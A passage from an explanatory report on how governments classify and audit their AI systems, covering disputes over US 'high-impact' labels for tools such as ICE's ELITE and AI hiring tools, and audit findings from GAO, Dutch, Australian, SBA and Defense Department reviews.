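Critics think the definition sets the threshold in the wrong place. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, calls it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be easier to establish whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The 2024 rules were closer to her view, since they covered AI that controlled or "significantly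 influenced" an outcome.

Agencies don't apply the current definition of "high-impact" consistently. Brookings found that ICE marked a use as not high-impact when its output wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, also part of DHS, marked similar uses as high-impact while noting that the output wasn't the *sole* basis. At the Justice Department, two offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one marked it as high-impact.

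The border agency's reading fits OMB's wording better. "A principal basis" allows for more than one, so an AI score and an officer's judgment can both be principal bases for a decision. OMB's definition applies with or without human oversight, so the officer's involvement doesn't determine whether the AI is covered.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label in 2025 and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label. Most agencies therefore haven't used the new definition to drop the label from large numbers of uses, but some systems with serious consequences did lose it, such as tools that help the FBI sort threats.

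### The case of ELITE

The sharpest disagreement is over ELITE, a tool that the software company Palantir developed for ICE. DHS decided that ELITE isn't high-impact. DHS says the tool extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and that officers check each lead before deciding what to do.

*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) compares this with reporting by the news site 404 Media, which reviewed internal ICE materials. According to those materials, ELITE can fill a map with potential deportation targets, compile a dossier on each person and score how likely an address is to be current. Later reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicate that ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas.

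If that is right, checking individual leads doesn't answer the objection. Officers who choose a neighbourhood because the map shows many targets there have already based a significant decision on the tool's output. Residents may be stopped even if ELITE never listed them. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues more broadly that DHS avoids the stricter category by pointing to human review.

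The public doesn't know how accurate ELITE is or how officers use it in a typical operation. This is a reason to treat it as high-impact, because the required testing and impact assessment would help answer both questions.

### The hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, sided with the agencies in August 2026. OPM director Scott Kupor advised department heads in a memo that AI generally isn't high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, review files before an offer or analyse hiring data. OPM chief information officer Adam Starr said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

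According to FedScoop, OPM accepts that human oversight alone doesn't exempt a tool. But it argues that an official who independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work has supplied a separate justification for the decision.

That works if the official does all of this for every applicant. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, an AI tool ranks them, and an official reads the top 20 applications closely. The official may have an independent reason for choosing one of the 20. But nobody has reviewed the other 380, and the ranking is the main reason they didn't get the job. By OPM's own test, the tool should count as high-impact for them.

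Anex-Ries thought the memo was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he considered applicant evaluation tools the most striking example of tools that can strongly affect an outcome but don't need the safeguards under the memo. ICE had classified its résumé-scoring tool as high-impact before retiring it, so at least one agency had read the rules more strictly than OPM now does.

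An agency could support a claim of independent review with evidence, for example by having officials judge a random sample of applications without the AI's rankings and comparing their choices with those made using the rankings. If the choices were very different, the rankings would be doing more than supporting the decision.

### What the public can check

The dispute over DHS continued into October, when Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), they also object that the public can't use the inventory to assess the risks and effects of specific systems. GAO had found in February that DHS's January inventory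 contained the required information, but this doesn't answer their objection, because an agency can fill in every field and still reveal very little.

One example is Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE officers use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. ICE began using it in May 2025. In January 2026, DHS reported that ICE hadn't finished the impact assessment or the monitoring procedures, and had no fail-safe or appeal process. In a version of the inventory dated 12 June, DHS answered the monitoring question with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established," but it didn't publish any monitoring results or an error rate. ICE also stated that it doesn't own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which Customs and Border Protection operates. The inventory doesn't include the border agency's test results, which someone misidentified by the app would want to see.

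Readers also can't see which AI uses an agency leaves out of its public inventory. Records released through a lawsuit show that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Some of the gap may be lawful, since agencies can withhold sensitive uses. But EconoTimes reports that DHS's inspector general found 66 uses that the department had kept out of public reporting without a formal justification.

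The inventory is most useful for finding gaps, contradictions and changes over time. Journalists discovered DHS's deleted answers only because they could compare two versions. OMB should therefore require agencies to keep old versions online and give each use a permanent reference number. Brookings also recommends consistent reference numbers and more detail on safeguards. For deployed high-impact uses, OMB could add the job title of the official who accepted the risk and a link to a public version of the impact assessment. Agencies should already have both on file, so publishing them would take little work except where sensitive details must be removed.

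## What have outside auditors found?

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory in March 2026 and listed no high-impact uses. Its inspector general later reported that the agency had left out a pilot for detecting loan fraud, which the inspector general considers high-impact. Auditors in the United States, Australia and the Netherlands have found similar gaps, including unclear responsibilities, missing records and agencies that don't know how well their systems work. The auditors have seldom measured a system's mistakes themselves.

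### Who can investigate, and what they can see

| | What starts an investigation | What the investigators can examine | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Its own plans or a request from parliament | Agency records and staff | Nothing; it makes recommendations |
| US inspector general | Its own plans, a complaint or a request from Congress | The agency's records, including unpublished ones | Nothing; it makes recommendations |
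| Court | A lawsuit | Evidence that the parties submit or the court demands | An end to the system, or a new decision |
| EU data protection authority | A complaint or its own inquiry | Personal data, equipment and premises | A ban on processing the data, and in some countries a fine |

An inspector general belongs to the agency but works independently of its managers. A national audit office usually reports to parliament. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records, but officials can still refuse to talk to its auditors. When GAO reviewed federal AI requirements in 2025, officials at OMB and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy declined to meet with them, though the latter office sent written comments.

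A court can stop a system without fully understanding it. In 2020, a court in The Hague considered SyRI, which combined government data to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The Dutch government did not disclose the risk model, so neither the court nor anyone else outside the government could check how it worked. Partly for this reason, the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. An audit office might have obtained the model but could not have ended its use.

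Data protection authorities mainly examine whether an agency uses personal data lawfully. DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the Dutch authority called a student-grant fraud algorithm "discriminatory in nature without any substantiation". The authority also found that the benefits agency UWV had illegally used algorithms to detect unemployment benefit fraud. The authority wouldn't normally ask whether such a tool finds enough fraud to justify its cost, which is a typical question for an audit office.

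### Checking the governance or testing the system

An auditor can examine how an agency manages a system, how the system behaves, or both. In a governance audit of the benefits agency's fraud tool, auditors would check who owns the tool, who accepted its risks and whether the file is complete. In a system test, they would run claims through the model. Suppose they test 500 honest claims from each of two groups of claimants, and the tool flags 10 in one group and 45 in the other. That gap is too large to be chance, but the agency could have a complete file and never have noticed it. The tool could also pass the test even if nobody at the agency has the power to switch it off.

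The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) plans to concentrate on governance audits, which need fewer technical skills, while it develops the ability to test "how AI tools operate in practice".

Dutch government inspectors examined a system's results more directly and found errors in Oxrec, an algorithm that the probation service uses to estimate the risk of reoffending (DutchNews.nl, 2026). The most serious error was that it underestimated the risk. An official, Westerik, could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the system, but thought it very unlikely. Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that Oxrec's use of postcodes could lead to indirect ethnic profiling. A governance audit might have found that warning in the ministry's files, but it probably would not have revealed that the risk scores were too low.

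In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020), the audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a method that combines the two approaches. It covers project governance, data, model development, use in production, and matters such as transparency and fairness. For each part, it lists risks, questions and the people who should be able to answer them. Auditors can start with the documentation and then, if they have the skills and access, rerun the model with the agency's code and data.

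The five offices warn that developers often focus on a numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness, transparency and legal compliance. They also warn that the official who wants the system may not explain the requirements well. An auditor of the fraud tool should therefore ask the claims director what the agency needed and the vendor what it optimised. If the director wanted few false flags and the vendor maximised the number of frauds caught, that would explain why model 4.0 flags so many more honest claims.

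### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit started developing its own tests before most governments had rules on AI. It had to write its own audit framework because the Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) includes this framework, which covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT controls and ethics.

The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied the framework to nine algorithms in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). The auditors chose a mix of simple and complex algorithms that were in use and affected many people or carried high risks. Three met all the requirements, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

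| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether people are medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
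| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreign nationals are already registered | No agreement with its contractor on who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office | Assesses passport photographs | Same gap; could not verify the algorithm's results |
| Enterprise agency | Helps decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Helps award housing benefits | Weak IT controls |
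| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

The passport case shows why an agency needs a way to test its software and a contract that makes clear who is responsible for testing. If the software rejected photographs of people with darker skin more often, the identity data office could not have found out for itself, and its contract didn't make clear who should check. Six of the nine organisations also didn't know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so they could not have ruled out unauthorised changes.

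The Court deliberately looked for risky algorithms, so the two-thirds figure does not estimate how many Dutch government algorithms fail. The Court cautioned against simply switching the risky ones off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm for personal budget applications, civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the problems. The Court found the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to conflict with her intentions. According to an NL Times (2024) headline, the police have discontinued the forecasting system. That removes the problem the Court found, but it isn't evidence that the police stopped because of the audit.

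### What the Dutch auditors did next

The Netherlands Court of Audit published a much broader survey, *Focus on AI in central government*, in October 2024. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using, were testing or had used. They had published only 5% of these systems in the national algorithm register. For more than half of the systems, they had not weighed the benefits against the risks. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether performance met expectations, and some organisations had never set a goal to measure against.

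This survey gives a better picture of the government as a whole than the nine audits, but it relies on the organisations' own answers. They classified most of their systems as minimal risk, and the Court concluded that they have an incentive to do so. US agencies have a similar incentive not to classify a use as high-impact.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has continued to examine individual systems. A letter from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) confirms that the Court was studying three algorithms that year in its annual audit of government accounts, as it had in previous years. In 2026, the Court examined iTrechter, a police algorithm. In its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, the Court also asked for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use for export checks, and rated export-control policy as mediocre.

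The advantage of including algorithms in the annual audit, rather than running a single large investigation, is that agencies know the auditors may return and parliament receives the findings alongside the accounts. In June 2026, the parliamentary committee on digital affairs sent the Court questions about that year's reports, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

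### Australia's tax office

In February 2025, ANAO published its first audit of how a government body governs AI. It chose the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), which had 43 of its own AI models in use in May 2024. The auditors rated the ATO's arrangements "partly effective" in all three areas they assessed: governing AI, building and deploying models, and monitoring them. They also examined the records of 14 models that the ATO had deployed since July 2023.

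The ATO had its own ethics rules for data projects but often didn't follow them. In August 2024, about 32 of its 43 models in use (74%) had no completed ethics assessment. ANAO found no evidence of continuing performance monitoring for the 14 recent models, although it found some examples in a set of models for work-related expense claims. The ATO had checked those models for two possible biases but had little evidence that it had considered whether the data were suitable.

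The auditors found that project teams had largely defined their roles while building the 14 models, but that responsibilities across the ATO, and for models and systems, weren't always clear. A model can therefore have nobody responsible for it once its development team moves on. The ATO appointed its chief data officer as accountable official in November 2024, but only use case owners, a newer role in Australia, are accountable for individual systems.

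The ATO agreed to all seven recommendations, which include defining responsibilities for each model, completing the missing ethics assessments and setting requirements for reproducibility and auditability. It planned to have a monitoring system for all its models by December 2026. The ATO lacked much of the evidence it would need to prove that its models hadn't treated taxpayers wrongly, though ANAO's audit can't show whether they had.

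### The Small Business Administration's missing pilot

GAO examined the SBA's AI inventory in May 2026. Federal requirements for such inventories date from 2020, but SBA officials couldn't explain why the agency had taken until 2026 to publish one, because records were missing and the staff responsible for AI reporting had changed. The agency paused all its AI use in March 2025 to review its policies, and a year later the pause still applied to everything except seven pilot or pre-pilot projects.

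The inspector general's September 2026 advisory covers the SBA's wider compliance with OMB's rules. Bracken reports that the agency had not convened its AI governance board, finished its AI strategy or set up a process for identifying high-impact uses. The lack of such a process made the dispute over the unlisted fraud pilot hard to settle. Managers told the inspector general that the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent.

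The managers' position looks weak because OMB presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact. Rebutting that presumption, or certifying the project as a pilot, would leave a record for an auditor to examine.

The stakes may also be growing. In January, the SBA signed a US$300,000 contract with Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot, and in July it said it was expanding the work. *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over US$10 billion in suspected fraud. The figures don't include how many of those borrowers the software identified. But if even 2% of the suspensions were mistaken, they would affect 3,000 borrowers.

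The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations. They include convening the board, listing every AI use in the agency and identifying high-impact uses better. The inspector general will close them only after seeing evidence that the agency has carried them out.

### Responsible AI at the Defense Department

The US Defense Department is exempt from the federal AI inventory, as GAO noted in July 2025, so the public depends more on auditors to learn how the department governs AI. At the request of a Senate committee, GAO reviewed the department's "Responsible AI" programme, its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, and published the review on 14 October 2026.

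The department divides responsibility between the centre and its components, such as the Army and the defence agencies. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) sets policy, provides guidance and training, and oversees the programme. Three parts of the CDAO's office have a major role in it:

- The Responsible AI Division handles assessment, testing and monitoring.
- The Policy Branch looks for gaps in the department's AI rules.
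- The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect and share lessons from the components.

Each component was supposed to designate or hire a Responsible AI lead. CDAO officials told GAO that this was among the first tasks the components completed. The lead helps the component carry out the whole programme, so the role is closer to that of Australia's accountable official than to that of one system's owner. In February 2026, the department's reported total was 378 AI uses, but officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

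Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the central office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out members' duties or how often they should meet. Of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan, 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

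Officials blamed the council's long break on other work, including a set of tools for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on GAO's findings, reports that during the break the Air Force had difficulty getting good practices from other components while building its own oversight. Officials from four components had problems in that period that they thought collaboration would have helped solve.

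GAO also surveyed ten components in the summer of 2025 about one AI use each:

| Question | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Has the component set up an oversight body in guidance, or started to? | Nine had |
| Do any requirements for this use match the department's Responsible AI principles? | Four said none did |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six had; four had not |
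| Will someone continuously monitor the output after deployment? | Seven said yes; three did not know |

Nearly every component had an oversight body, but several respondents couldn't say whether anyone would monitor the system they had described. An oversight body can't fix this unless it assigns someone to do the monitoring. GAO cautions that ten uses can't represent the whole department. GAO also relied on the components' own answers and did not test the systems.

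In January 2026, the department adopted a strategy that calls for an "AI first" military and much faster adoption. In its 2022 plan, the department argued that people adopt AI faster when they have reason to trust it, though its leaders could argue that more committees and posts would slow adoption. The new strategy also requires AI models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. The department's own checks matter more if it relies less on vendors' restrictions.

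The DoD inspector general had reported related problems in November 2024. It found that the CDAO was late with an AI policy and a plan for carrying out the department's AI strategy. As a result, others in the department weren't sure what the CDAO was responsible for, and the division of work with the chief information officer was confused.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email.

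### Which failures recur?

| Audit | Unclear roles or missing people | Missing records | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Dutch algorithms, 2022 | Two organisations had not agreed duties with contractors | Six did not know who had access | One could not verify its results; the police did not check for bias |
| Dutch survey, 2024 | Not a main finding | 5% of systems in the register | Unknown for 35% of systems in use |
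| Australian tax office, 2025 | Responsibilities for models not always clear | 74% of models without a completed ethics assessment | No regular monitoring |
| SBA, 2026 | Governance board not convened | Fraud pilot missing from the inventory | Not a main finding |
| Defense Department, 2026 | Seven of ten posts vacant; council without a charter | No matching requirements for four of ten uses | Three of ten did not know whether monitoring would continue |

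Other auditors describe the same pattern. In April 2025, New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reported that the state had no inventory of its AI and gave agencies too little central guidance. In January 2026, the inspector general for Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track and resolve the risks of its generative AI chat tools. The department's inventory would not reveal this gap because it covers the safeguards for each listed use, not whether the health service has an overall process for managing risks.

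Records are often missing because staff have left or no one is clearly responsible for them. At the SBA, staff left without documenting why the agency hadn't published an inventory, so their successors couldn't explain it. At the ATO, unclear responsibility for models in use makes it less likely that someone will complete an overdue assessment. A new template wouldn't fix either problem unless someone were responsible for filling it in.

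Auditors found more systems with unknown performance than systems with proven poor performance. This is partly because an auditor who asks for documents will mostly discover missing documents, and a system without an assessment may still work well. The Dutch organisations thought that 82 of the 141 AI systems they had stopped using performed as well as expected or better. But they were judging their own systems, and without a goal and regular measurements, neither they nor an auditor could show that the judgment was right.

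### Did agencies repair what the auditors found?

Agencies usually agree with auditors but are slower to act. In December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations on AI to 19 agencies after finding that 15 of 20 agencies had incomplete or inaccurate inventories. GAO reported that three agencies had carried out a total of four recommendations (11%) by July 2025.

None of those four recommendations fixed an inventory. The Office of Personnel Management completed two about temporary staff placements for building AI skills, and the Transportation Department completed a third by sending plans to OMB. OMB got credit for the fourth because President Biden's 2023 AI order contained a timetable for new guidance, as GAO had asked. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025.

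The figure is low partly because the rules changed. Agencies had to adapt to new OMB memoranda in 2024 and 2025, and some had planned their corrections around the old ones. The count also predates the inventories agencies published in 2026, which may have fixed some of the errors. Still, 15 of the recommendations were for agencies to complete their inventories and match them to OMB's instructions, which they could have done under either president.

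The Defense Department's record on AI is also mixed. In response to an earlier audit, it set up a yearly review of its AI strategy, which satisfied GAO. DoD OIG closed one of the two recommendations in its 2024 report and recorded that the department agreed to the other. But in September 2025, GAO listed two of its three December 2023 recommendations on identifying the department's AI workforce as open and the third as partly addressed. The department had sent no new information since an August 2024 plan, which set dates as late as March 2027. It will find it harder to fill the seven vacant Responsible AI posts if it doesn't know which of its staff work on AI.

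An auditor's follow-up is most useful when it checks the original fault as well as the paperwork. At the ATO, for example, auditors could choose ten of the models that lacked ethics assessments, read the assessments completed since, and ask what the ATO changed as a result. They could then check whether the new monitoring system had detected any problems and who responded. ANAO's *Data governance in the Australian Taxation Office* lists a related subject as a possible future audit, but ANAO has not committed to it.
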